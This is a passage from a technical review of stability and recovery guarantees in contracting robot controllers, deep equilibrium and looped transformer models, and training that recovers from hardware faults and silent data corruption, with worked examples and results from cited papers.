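Only some choices of the matrices give a contraction, so training adjusts a list of unconstrained numbers θ, and a fixed formula turns any θ into matrices that give one. For the one-dimensional rule x → ax + u, the formula could be a = 0.9·tanh θ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the contraction factor stays below 0.9 whatever value gradient descent gives θ. If a fault corrupts θ, the rule still contracts, but its fixed point may move.

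Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, used such a network to imitate expert movements. The network's state passes through a linear map and a chain of invertible layers to give a planned path, which a separate low-level controller turns into motor commands. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert without any guarantee, and with two methods that guarantee arrival at the target but not the route taken. The tasks were handwriting motions and demonstrations of a robot arm handling objects. Each test run started from a random point near the start of a demonstration. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the demonstrations:

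| Task (state variables) | Behavioural cloning | Better of the two stable methods | Contracting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (2) | 8.63 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Handwriting (4) | 19.25 | 2.33 | 1.09 |
| Robot arm (6) | 11.05 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Robot arm (14) | 44.98 | 6.88 | 2.68 |

On the 14-variable tasks, cloning did almost as well as the contracting policy when runs began at the demonstrated starting points (1.75 against 1.68). Its much larger error in the table therefore comes from failing to recover. Abyaneh and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error, 0.49 for the first row. The bound depends on a constant they estimated by random sampling, so 0.49 is not a rigorous limit.

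They then ran the policies in a simulator on an arm lifting an object and a wheeled robot following a curve. Over 50 unfamiliar starts each, the average path error was 3.68 for the arm and 1.94 for the wheeled robot, using a measure that ignores differences in timing. The proof of contraction covers only the planned path. After the start, the plan's equations use no measurements from the robot, so a push to the arm affects the plan only if the planner restarts from the arm's new position. Whether the arm follows the plan depends on the low-level controller.

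*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) puts a recurrent equilibrium network inside a quadrotor's feedback loop. A conventional controller stabilises the drone, and an internal model predicts its next state. The network receives the gap between the measured and predicted states and adds a correction to the controller's output. If the model is exact, this gap is the outside disturbance, which doesn't depend on the correction. The correction is therefore a bounded input to a loop that already contracts, and cannot destabilise that loop. If the model is wrong, the gap also depends on the control input, so the network's output feeds back into its own input, and the proof needs a limit on how strongly the network reacts.

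In 30 simulated flights with an external force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, the new controller crashed once. The same controller without the network crashed twice, and model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, crashed eight times. When the drone was 30% heavier than the model assumed, the new controller never crashed, the version without the network crashed twice, and model predictive control crashed three times. Training included random forces of up to 20 newtons but never a wrong mass, so the second test is better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions. On a real drone in strong wind, the new controller tracked its path more closely than the other two.

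*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this type of design preserves contraction for nonlinear machines whose full state is measured, and for linear machines that are only partly observed. The proof does not cover machines that are both nonlinear and partly observed, as many robots are.

### Training a metric with the policy

Pries and Ryll needed a stabilising controller to start from. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that makes a four-legged robot do a handstand, with a second network that outputs a contraction metric M(x) for each state x. Only the policy runs on the real robot. The second network receives positions and velocities from the simulator that the policy does not.

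Let e be the gap between the actual and desired states, and let V = eᵀM(x)e. The training loss includes the penalty

max(0, V̇/V + α + ε),

where V̇ is the rate of change of V, α is the required rate of decrease and ε is a safety margin. The penalty is zero when V shrinks fast enough. It applies only at states that the simulated robots visit, and only in the direction e, whereas a contraction metric has to satisfy its condition at every state and in every direction.

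The robot had to stay within 0.8 metres of its starting point on a moving platform. In a table covering 2,500 episodes, ContractionPPO never failed. The failure rates were 20% for RMA, a method that adapts to changes in terrain and load, 99% for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without the learned metric, and 100% for a third method, TumblerNet. The accompanying text gives average rates of 10%, 38%, 89% and 100% for the four methods in the same order. The ranking is the same, but the exact figures are uncertain. Replacing the learned metric with ordinary distance led to failure in every episode.

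Zinage and colleagues then put the real robot in winds of 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, far stronger than any disturbance in training. It stayed inside the circle and returned to a steady posture. They report this test only for ContractionPPO, so it doesn't show how much the metric contributed.

The theorem meant to extend the guarantee to the real robot contains a sign error. The contraction condition requires a certain matrix plus α times the identity to have no positive eigenvalue. The proof bounds the first matrix by C, a sum of norms, which cannot be negative. The largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix is therefore at most C + α, but this bound is always positive, so it can never prove contraction. The printed bound is C − α, which makes faster contraction easier to prove. If the state x changes at the rate x with no control, and M = 1, then C = 2. Setting α = 3 satisfies the printed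 condition, even though every displacement grows like eᵗ. The case for ContractionPPO therefore rests on its experiments.

### Proving contraction over a whole region

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) replaces the penalty at sampled states with a bound that covers every state in a box. Once the training loss reaches zero, the contraction condition holds throughout the box, so no separate verification is needed.

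Keeping the bounds tight is difficult. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a quantity as independent, so for x between 0 and 1 it bounds x − x only between −1 and 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues rearrange the contraction condition so that quantities are repeated less. In their one-variable example, where contraction requires a value of at most 0, the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 and the rearranged form gives −5 to 0. With 10 state variables, the condition involves a matrix of 100 entries, each with its own range. Testing every combination of extreme values would take more than 10³⁰ checks, but a 1994 theorem reduces this to 1,024.

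*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) presented the first verified neural contraction metric for a machine with a neural controller, in this case a pendulum. Harapanahalli and colleagues later certified a quadrotor model with 10 state variables after 644 seconds of training on a desktop computer. The certified region is a box that extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction and allows speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

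Contraction throughout the box does not guarantee recovery from every state in it, because the drone may leave the box before it recovers. Some simulated trajectories did leave, though they came back. The simplest version of the guarantee covers starting states within R/√50 of the reference path, where R is small enough that every state within R of the path lies in the box. The 50 comes from the bounds on the metric. For a drone hovering at the centre, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians caps R, so the guarantee covers displacements of at most about 5.6 centimetres. Measuring distance with the learned metric might extend the guarantee, but that distance is hard to compute.

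The guaranteed recovery is also slow. After t seconds, the error is at most √50·e^(−0.1t) times its initial size, and this bound takes almost 20 seconds to drop below the initial error. The proof does not account for limits on the control input, which real motors have.

### Correcting the input only when necessary

Learning by trial and error on a hydraulic actuator is dangerous because a bad action can produce a very large force. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the real machine. The policy adjusts two gains that set how strongly an existing force controller reacts to errors. During training, a filter adds the smallest correction to the control input needed to satisfy the contraction condition.

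Suppose x changes at the rate u, the target is 0 and the required contraction rate is 0.1. If distance is measured in the ordinary way, the condition is xu ≤ −0.1x². At x = 2, the input u can be at most −0.2. The filter leaves an input of −1 unchanged but lowers an input of +1 to −0.2.

Maitan and colleagues trained a metric for the actuator on simulated trajectories labelled stable or unstable. As with ContractionPPO, the training penalises violations of the contraction condition only at sampled states, so neither work proves contraction over a region. The filter enforces the condition only in the direction of the force error, although the state has eight variables.

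Maitan and colleagues tested the filter on hardware with randomly chosen gains, many with the wrong sign. The system became unstable without the filter but stayed stable with it. The contraction condition failed at about 75% of steps before correction and 37.5% afterwards. The average correction was 0.3% of the maximum output, and the filter made no corrections to a well-tuned controller. At gains above 100, the filter could not prevent instability. The researchers suggest that sensor noise distorted the metric or that 100 corrections per second were too few, and they restricted the gains during training.

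When the target force oscillated twice a second, the policy trained on hardware followed it with a typical error of 11.3 newtons, compared with 13.0 for both a policy trained only in simulation and a controller with fixed gains. At one cycle every two seconds, the fixed-gain controller did better, with an error of 3.3 newtons against 5.5. These figures measure tracking during normal operation, not recovery from a disturbance.

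### From the simulator to the machine

How wrong can a simulator be before a guarantee proved in it stops applying to the machine? Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the model error as a disturbance of size at most ε₀ + ε₁|e|, where |e| is the distance between the real and target trajectories. The constant ε₀ covers errors that are present even on the target trajectory, and ε₁ covers errors that grow with distance from it. Let α be the contraction rate in the simulator, and let the metric's squared scale lie between m and m′. The rate that remains on the machine is

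α′ = α − ε₁·√(m′/m).

If α′ is positive, the machine still recovers, and its long-run error is at most √(m′/m)·(ε₀ + d)/α′, where d is the largest outside disturbance.

For example, if a simulated state changes at the rate −2x and the real one at −1.5x + 0.3, the model error is 0.5x + 0.3. In ordinary distance, α′ is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The long-run limit is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, which is exactly where the machine settles.

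If the real rate is 0.5x + 0.3, then ε₁ is 2.5, which exceeds α, and the machine diverges. A real rate of −4.5x + 0.3 gives the same ε₁, but that machine recovers faster than the simulated one. So a machine whose error exceeds the margin may still recover, but its recovery is unproved. Without contraction, Tsukamoto and colleagues give only a bound that grows exponentially, here by a factor of about 90 per second.

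For the certified quadrotor, α is 0.1 and √(m′/m) is about 7.1, so ε₁ must be below 0.014. A constant model error of only 0.01 raises the long-run limit by about 0.7. The box allows tilts of up to 0.39 radians, so this error could take the drone outside the region where the proof applies.

Engineers also have to establish ε₀ and ε₁ for the real machine. They can measure the model's error at sampled states, but to bound the error between samples, they need to know how sharply both the model and the real dynamics can change there.

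### Tasks with several good outcomes

*Verifying k-Contraction without Computing k-Compounds* (2022) notes that a contracting system cannot have more than one equilibrium. A robot that should stay at whichever of two docks is nearer therefore can't have a globally contracting controller. When Abyaneh and Boroujeni's group trained their imitation policy on several demonstrations of arm movements, it contracted towards an average of them. An average is useless if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because the path between them hits it.

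In *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) guard against a related problem in policies that generate each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. They added a penalty that encourages these steps to contract, which makes the chosen action less sensitive to numerical errors. In a two-dimensional test with several distinct groups of suitable actions, the generated actions tended to gather near the centre of each group. They warn that too strong a penalty can eliminate variety among the actions altogether, so they limit the penalty.

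One alternative is to certify a separate contraction region around each acceptable outcome, but this gives no guarantee between regions. Another is 2-contraction, which requires the system to shrink areas instead of lengths. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) explains that every bounded trajectory of a 2-contracting system converges to the set of equilibria if the system's rule doesn't change with time. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium a disturbed system will reach, so it guarantees recovery only if all of them are acceptable.

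## Fixed points in equilibrium networks and looped transformers

At every time step, a recurrent equilibrium network in a robot's controller has to solve an equation with the vector w on both sides. Some networks consist almost entirely of such an equation. An ordinary deep network passes its activations through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. If all the layers share one set of weights, the stack becomes a loop,

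z → f(z; x),

where z is the vector of activations and x is the input. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed skipping the loop and solving directly for its fixed point, the z that satisfies z = f(z; x). They called the result a deep equilibrium model. Looped transformers, which several groups scaled up into language models in 2025 and 2026, do run the loop, usually for a limited number of passes. In either design, if a fault corrupts z partway through, the remaining steps may repair it.

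### Solving for the fixed point

The 2019 model uses Broyden's method, a general equation solver, to find where f(z; x) − z is zero, as *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) explains. This fixed point is what an infinitely deep network with shared weights would output. According to *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021), training can compute gradients at the fixed point alone, which saves a lot of memory.

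A solver can find a fixed point even when repeatedly applying the rule moves nearby states away from it. For the input x = 3, the rule z → 3z − 2x has the fixed point 3, which a solver finds at once. But applying the rule repeatedly from 3.1 gives 3.3, 3.9 and 5.7. Whether a deep equilibrium model recovers from a corrupted state therefore depends on the solver as well as the network.

The general design also leaves open whether a fixed point exists and whether there is only one. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) presents a version that settles both questions. Its layer is z = σ(Wz + u), where u depends on the input and σ is a standard activation function. Training can only reach matrices W for which some positive m satisfies

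vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m·|v|² for every vector v.

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) shows why a condition of this type helps. Under the paper's version of the condition, the fixed point is the minimum of a strongly convex function, which has exactly one minimum.

For a single unit, the condition is W ≤ 1 − m. W can be arbitrarily negative, so the layer need not be a contraction. If W = −3, u = 4 and σ(a) = max(0, a), the only fixed point is 1. Starting from 1.1, the loop gives 0.7, 1.9 and 0, then alternates between 4 and 0 forever. The monotone network instead uses a solver that moves part of the way at each step. With a step size of 0.1, the solver's rule is z → max(0, 0.6z + 0.4), which has the same fixed point and a contraction factor of 0.6. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) restates the general result that such solvers reduce the error by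 a constant factor per step. This proof of recovery applies to the solver's steps and would not cover running the layer as a plain loop.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) brought the equilibrium approach back to language modelling, with models of 140 to 770 million parameters. An ordinary transformer makes a first guess at the output, and a smaller network refines the guess until its steps are small relative to the state or it reaches a maximum number of steps. During training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that the researchers could then remove the refinement network with little loss of quality.

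### Existence, local stability and contraction

A loop can have a fixed point without returning to it after a disturbance, and it can return without being a contraction. Papers on looped models don't always distinguish these three properties.

The existence of a fixed point is the easiest property to prove. Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. For example, if F maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then F(z) − z is at least 0 at z = 0 and at most 0 at z = 1. Since F is continuous, F(z) − z must equal 0 somewhere in the interval, and that z is a fixed point.

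Buehlmaier applies the theorem to a loop of the form

z → a·z + f(z; x),

where f is the update from a transformer block and a, the carry, is the fraction of the old state that each pass keeps. Everything in f goes through layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations to a standard spread, so the length of f never exceeds some bound b. A state of length at most b/(1 − a) then moves to one of length at most

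a·b/(1 − a) + b = b/(1 − a).

When a is below 1, the loop maps this ball into itself and so has a fixed point there. The same calculation shows that the state stays bounded in every run, but not that it settles. For example, z → −tanh(2z) keeps the state between −1 and 1, and its only fixed point is 0. Starting from 0.01, the state moves to −0.02, 0.04 and −0.08, and ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96.

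If the Jacobian of the loop's update has a spectral radius below 1 at a fixed point, the loop is locally stable there, but the basin of attraction may be tiny. The loop returns to the fixed point from any state if its update is a contraction.

Buehlmaier's small looped transformers were locally stable at every fixed point the loop reached but, like the shear matrix, were not contractions in ordinary distance. The models had random weights, 32 activations per token and ten initialisations for each carry. The operator norm averaged 1.88 at a carry of 0.3 and 1.07 at a carry of 0.9.

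| Carry | Mean spectral radius | Passes to shrink a disturbance a hundredfold at that rate | Initialisations that did not settle in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.841 | 27 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 42 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.947 | 85 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 175 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 382 | 2 of 10 |

Every fixed point Buehlmaier found was locally stable, but the search method makes this unsurprising. Buehlmaier found the fixed points by running the loop, which almost never converges to one that repels nearby states. By Brouwer's theorem, the initialisations that did not settle also have fixed points, but Buehlmaier did not locate them, so their stability is unknown.

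Increasing the carry, a, brings the operator norm closer to 1 because it makes the settled state larger, and layer normalisation makes the block less sensitive to disturbances in a larger state. Layer normalisation gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), so a disturbance of a given size has a tenth of the effect at the larger scale. The settled state grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a), and the block's sensitivity falls by the same factor. In the measurements, the block amplified disturbances by at most about 2.5·(1 − a). Adding the carry gives an upper bound of a + 2.5·(1 − a) for the whole loop, which is 2.05 at a carry of 0.3 and 1.15 at 0.9. This bound approaches 1 but never drops below it, so it cannot prove contraction.

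A larger carry also slows recovery. If a disturbance adds the same amount to every activation of a token, layer normalisation subtracts it, so f does not respond. Only the carry shrinks the disturbance, by the factor a per pass, which proves that the spectral radius is at least a. When each activation had its own carry, one large carry was enough to slow the whole loop. With all 32 carries at 0.5, the state settled in 168 passes, and with one of them raised to 0.99 it took 1,535.

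Larger networks did not remove the problem. At a carry of 0.9, 29% of 100 initialisations failed to settle at a width of 256, compared with 17–20% at smaller widths. In a more encouraging, direct test of recovery, Buehlmaier shrank the activations and the input until the block became extremely sensitive, then added disturbances. Some disturbances grew 147-fold over the next eight passes, but every disturbed run returned to its original fixed point.

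### Forgetting the disturbance but not the input

A loop that recovers from every disturbance to its state may also lose all information about its input. This happens when the input sets only the starting state and the update rule is a contraction, because the loop then converges to the same point for every input. For example, repeatedly applying z → 0.5z + 1 converges to 2 whether z starts at 7 or 700.

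Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that having many fixed points only slightly reduces this problem. A continuous line of fixed points would need an eigenvalue of exactly 1, because the rule leaves a small step along the line unchanged. Under a mild assumption, almost no choice of weights gives such an eigenvalue. For example, the rule z → z fixes every number, but changing it to z → 0.999z leaves only 0 fixed. For almost all weights, the fixed points are therefore isolated, and the input can only select one from a predetermined list by starting the loop in its basin.

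Training a network to select the right basin is also hard. After T passes, the effect of a small change in the starting state is a product of T Jacobians, which shrinks exponentially as the state converges. If each pass multiplies the effect by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 passes, so almost no gradient reaches the starting state. If the Jacobian's spectral radius at the fixed point is above 1, the loop doesn't reach that point in practice.

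The remedy is to feed the input in at every pass, which Labovich calls recall. The rule z → 0.5z + x has the fixed point 2x. It still halves any displacement of z, but its answer now varies smoothly with x. In general, if J is the Jacobian with respect to the state at the fixed point z*, and its spectral radius is below 1, the sensitivity to the input converges to

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x,

which need not be zero. In the example it is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad feed their first guess into every refinement step for the same reason.

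Recall also limits what the loop can repair. If a fault corrupts the stored copy of x, every later pass uses the corrupted copy, and the loop reliably converges to the answer for that corrupted input.

Labovich's proof concerns recall alone. The case for also normalising the output of each pass is that this can shrink the Jacobian, and it rests mainly on experiments. Labovich trained one-layer transformers with about a million parameters on easy problems, using up to 30 passes, and tested them on harder ones with 500 passes. For chess, the harder puzzles had higher ratings; for sudoku, they needed more backtracking. The prefix-sum task asks for the running parity of a string of bits, and the strings grew from 32 bits in training to 512 in the test. The table gives the percentage of hard problems solved completely, for the best configuration of each type, averaged over ten runs:

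| Design | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without recall | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Recall, output not normalised | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
| Recall, output normalised | 41.3 | 34.7 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary 15-layer network | 40.5 | 0.2 | – |

Without recall, one configuration solved 95% of new 32-bit strings and none of the 512-bit ones. This fits the theory, because a longer string changes the size of the state, and a list of fixed points learned at one size is no use at another. The ordinary network had at least eight times as many parameters, so recall's advantage did not come from having more parameters.

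Results from the sudoku models weaken the evidence for a link between convergence and solving puzzles. Labovich ran each configuration on five validation puzzles and checked whether the state converged. The most accurate configuration, which solved 37.1% of hard puzzles in this set of runs, converged on only two of the five. Another, with recall but no output normalisation, converged on four but solved no hard puzzles. Labovich describes the stability conditions as necessary rather than sufficient. Five puzzles are very few, but these results make even "necessary" look too strong.

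### Parcae and its stability argument

Looped language models often fail during training because their activations grow without limit. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to the part of the loop that carries the old state forward. They write one pass as

z → Az + Bx + R(z, x),

where A and B are matrices and R contains the attention and other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Dropping R leaves a linear system, which is stable when the spectral radius of A is below 1. Earlier designs either simply added the input to the state, which makes A the identity with a spectral radius of exactly 1, or let training choose A freely. In the runs that diverged, training had pushed the spectral radius to 1 or above.

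Parcae makes that impossible by keeping every entry of the diagonal matrix A between 0 and 1, whatever values are learned. Each entry has the form exp(−Δ·exp(s)), where s and the positive step size Δ are learned. With Δ = 1, for example, s = 0 gives an entry of 0.37 and s = −3 gives 0.95. The tanh formula similarly kept the robot controller's network contracting for any parameter value.

Unlike the controller's proof, which covers the whole network, Parcae's argument leaves out R. For example, the linear part of the map z → 0.5z + 2·tanh(z) has a factor of 0.5, but small disturbances around the fixed point 0 grow by a factor of about 2.5 per pass. The state then moves to another fixed point near 4 or −4, depending on its sign, so a push across zero changes the outcome permanently. If R is bounded, Parcae's constraint ensures that the activations stay bounded and a fixed point exists, as Buehlmaier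 proved for the smaller models, but it does not ensure that the state returns after a disturbance.

As a way to stabilise training, the constraint works well. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. An unconstrained loop trained successfully only at the lowest, one with extra normalisation at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five. They then trained Parcae and ordinary transformers of equal size on the same data, with eight passes through the loop at test time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and Core is an average over a set of benchmark tasks:

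| Parameters | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, transformer | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

Parcae does more computation per token than a transformer of the same size, so the table shows a saving in parameters, not in computation. Running more passes than were used in training brought almost no further gain.

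*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) controls the same quantity differently, by multiplying the carried state by a set factor at every sublayer. The factors compound, so eight sublayers at 0.95 leave 66% of the old state after one pass.

A diagonal A can make the loop lose intermediate results that it still needs. Each entry shrinks its activation at a separate rate, so after many passes only the slowest-fading activations retain anything from the early ones. Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026), in *Rotate the Loop*, replaced the diagonal with rotations that also shrink the state. These still have a spectral radius below 1, but they preserve the angles between signals within each group of activations. On a task of multiplying 128 permutations of five objects, the best version got the final product right 89% of the time after 32 passes, against 69% for the diagonal. Rotations with several other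 groupings of the activations did worse than the diagonal.

### Which language models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 passes on school mathematics problems. Parcae, Huginn (3.5 billion parameters), and a version of Llama that another group had converted into a loop all settled quickly. Each layer inside the loop reached its own fixed point, so the activations kept repeating the same cycle. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting. It receives the input only at the start and was trained with just four passes. It performs well at four passes, so a loop can evidently be useful without converging, as long as it isn't run for longer.

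Even in Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens followed some other pattern, such as an orbit, instead of settling to a fixed point. A long system prompt raised the share to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems then contained at least one such token. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye.

One experiment tested the effect of stability by replacing Parcae's matrix A with a single number and training 140-million-parameter models with values from 0.25 to 1.0. Training used 8 passes on average and never more than 16. At 1.0, the activations kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran more passes than it had in training. At the lower values, perplexity stayed steady. Almost nothing else differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the linear part matters at this size, even though the stability argument ignores the rest of the network.

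The training method also affects how well a looped model tolerates extra passes. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Huginn-style model with exactly 5 passes and then ran it for 64. When training computed gradients through all five passes, the extra ones raised perplexity by more than 25%. When it used only the last two, the rise was at most 2%. A plausible explanation is that the shorter method takes the state before those two passes as given, and so trains the model to improve whatever state it has reached. Huang and colleagues also prove that a token's state converges to the same point whether the model computes it using the earlier tokens' intermediate states or only their final ones. The proof assumes that the update is a contraction, which they did not establish for their models.

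### A stable fixed point without the answer

Buehlmaier also trained a small looped model on a task with a known answer. The input is one of 14 symbols, followed by six blanks and a question mark, where the model has to repeat the symbol. Each position can read only itself and the position before it, so the symbol moves one place per pass. It needs seven passes to reach the question mark, and training always used eight.

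The model was right every time after eight passes, but its accuracy fell to 89% after nine and 42% after ten. From twelve passes onwards it did no better than guessing, including after the state had settled at a fixed point. Yet training had made the fixed point more stable. On two test inputs, the spectral radius of the local Jacobian there was about 0.72, down from 0.84 before training. At the eighth pass, when the model answered correctly, the spectral radius was 1.24 on one input and 1.66 on the other, a sign that nearby states were still moving apart.

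A proof that this loop returns to its fixed point would be correct, but it would guarantee a return to a state from which the model can no longer read out the answer. Buehlmaier did not train a separate readout to look for the symbol, so some trace of it may survive in that state. Training with a random number of passes between 7 and 16 widened the range that gave useful answers to roughly those numbers of passes, but it reduced accuracy somewhat, and the answers still deteriorated outside that range.

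## Recovery of the training process after a fault

Unlike a corrupted activation in a looped model, which can spoil one answer, a fault during training can change the weights that every later step starts from. Training may still repair the damage, since each step moves the weights towards lower loss from wherever they are. To study this recovery, we can treat the weights as the state and one training step as the update rule F.

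Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, calculated how many extra steps the repair can take. They let a perturbation δ(k) hit the weights just before each step:

x(k+1) = F(x(k) + δ(k)).

The perturbation can be a memory error, a rounding error, or a return to an earlier saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) after a crash.

### The cost of a fault in training steps

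Let x* be the best setting of the weights, and suppose that some factor c below 1 satisfies

|F(x) − x*| ≤ c·|x − x*| for every x.

This condition is weaker than contraction because it compares each state only with x*, not with every other state. Gradient descent with a suitable step size meets it if the loss is strongly convex.

Let R be the initial distance to x*. Without faults, the distance after k steps is at most cᵏ·R. With faults, each step gives

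|x(k+1) − x*| ≤ c·(|x(k) − x*| + |δ(k)|).

Applying this repeatedly, and assuming that the faults have stopped by step k, gives

|x(k) − x*| ≤ cᵏ·(R + D),

where D adds up the sizes of the faults, each divided by c to the power of the step at which it occurs. In the bound, the faults have the same effect as starting the run a distance D further away. Getting within ε of the optimum takes log(R/ε)/log(1/c) steps without faults and log((R + D)/ε)/log(1/c) with them. The difference doesn't depend on ε:

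extra steps ≤ log(1 + D/R) / log(1/c).

With c = 0.99, R = 100 and a single fault of size 10 at step 200, D is 10/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 75, and the fault delays training by at most about 55 steps. If the fault occurs at step 600 instead, D is about 4,158 and the maximum delay is about 373 steps. The later fault can cause a longer delay because there is more progress to lose. By step 600 the distance to the optimum is at most 0.24, and the fault raises that limit to 10.24, which was the limit for the undisturbed run at about step 227. If both faults occur, the maximum delay is about 375 steps. The earlier fault adds fewer than two steps because training has almost eliminated its effect by step 600.

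Qiao and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds for every fault, since a perturbation directly away from the optimum can add as many training steps as the bound allows, though most faults add fewer. In their experiments with a simple classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, random perturbations added far fewer steps than the bound allowed, while perturbations directed away from the optimum added nearly as many as it allowed. Resetting a random subset of the weights to their initial values, which resembles a real failure, added nearly as many steps as the directed perturbations.

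The condition also fails for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Its step size usually has to shrink over time for the weights to settle, so later steps repair less. In the case Qiao and colleagues sketch, the effect of a fault fades in proportion to 1/k. The effect of a fault at step 600 then takes 5,400 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, compared with 229 steps at c = 0.99.

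### Smaller perturbations from checkpoints

The bound suggests that training would need less extra work to recover from a crash if the perturbation were smaller. Large training jobs spread the weights over several machines. If one machine fails, the usual procedure reloads the whole model from the last checkpoint, including the weights on machines that are still working. Qiao and colleagues built SCAR, a system that reloads only the lost weights. If a random quarter of the weights is lost, the squared size of the perturbation is on average a quarter of what a full reload would cause, so its typical size is half.

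SCAR also saves an eighth of the weights eight times as often, choosing those that have changed most since their last save. This writes the same amount of data as saving all the weights at the usual interval. After a failure that destroyed half the weights, the two measures together reduced the number of repeated steps by 78–95% compared with a full reload. The models were small, and the theorem is of little help for two of them, a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent and an image network with five layers of weights. For those two, the reduction is an experimental result that the theorem motivated but does not imply.

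Qiao and colleagues warn that the bound may not hold when the loss has several basins of attraction. For example, suppose a model has one weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero at both 1 and −1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 follows w → 1.1w − 0.1w³. If a fault moves the weight from 1 to 0.1, training returns it to 1. If the fault moves it to −0.1, training takes it to −1. The loss returns to zero in both cases, but in the second the weight does not return to 1. Whether the second case counts as recovery depends on the desired set. It does for a developer who only wants low loss, but one who had verified some other property of the model at w = 1 would have to verify it again.

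### Silent errors on real machines

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because a hardware error produces a wrong result without any warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

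Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that gives bit-identical results on healthy machines, so any difference must have come from the faulty hardware. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values from the attention layers were wrong, while others made no errors for long periods. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large, but when the researchers reset the weights to the healthy values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length.

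Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training a 32-layer language model from scratch. The loss was almost identical on all the machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights quickly began to drift too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though the error rates differed. They infer that the shape of the loss drives the drift and that the errors only trigger it. The result resembles the two-basin example in that the weights diverge while the loss stays close to that of the error-free run.

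Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions gave mostly the same results. Models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as the model trained on a healthy machine, and reshuffling the training data changed the answers at least as much as the faults did. On one mathematics task, a model from a faulty machine answered 42% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model, compared with 57% for a model trained on reshuffled data.

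On a reading-comprehension task, however, the loss spiked on several machines. Two of these runs stabilised and finished with 90.3% accuracy, against 90.8% on the healthy machine. In a third, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong. That run might have recovered with more steps.

These experiments used one machine at a time and relatively short runs. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in training from scratch, but they note that spikes occur in larger runs.

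### Faults injected on purpose

Researchers can't choose when or where real faults occur. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created faults by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on a GPU. They trained LLaMA models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. The 16-bit format used in the experiments stores each number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a few digits of precision. Changing the second-highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

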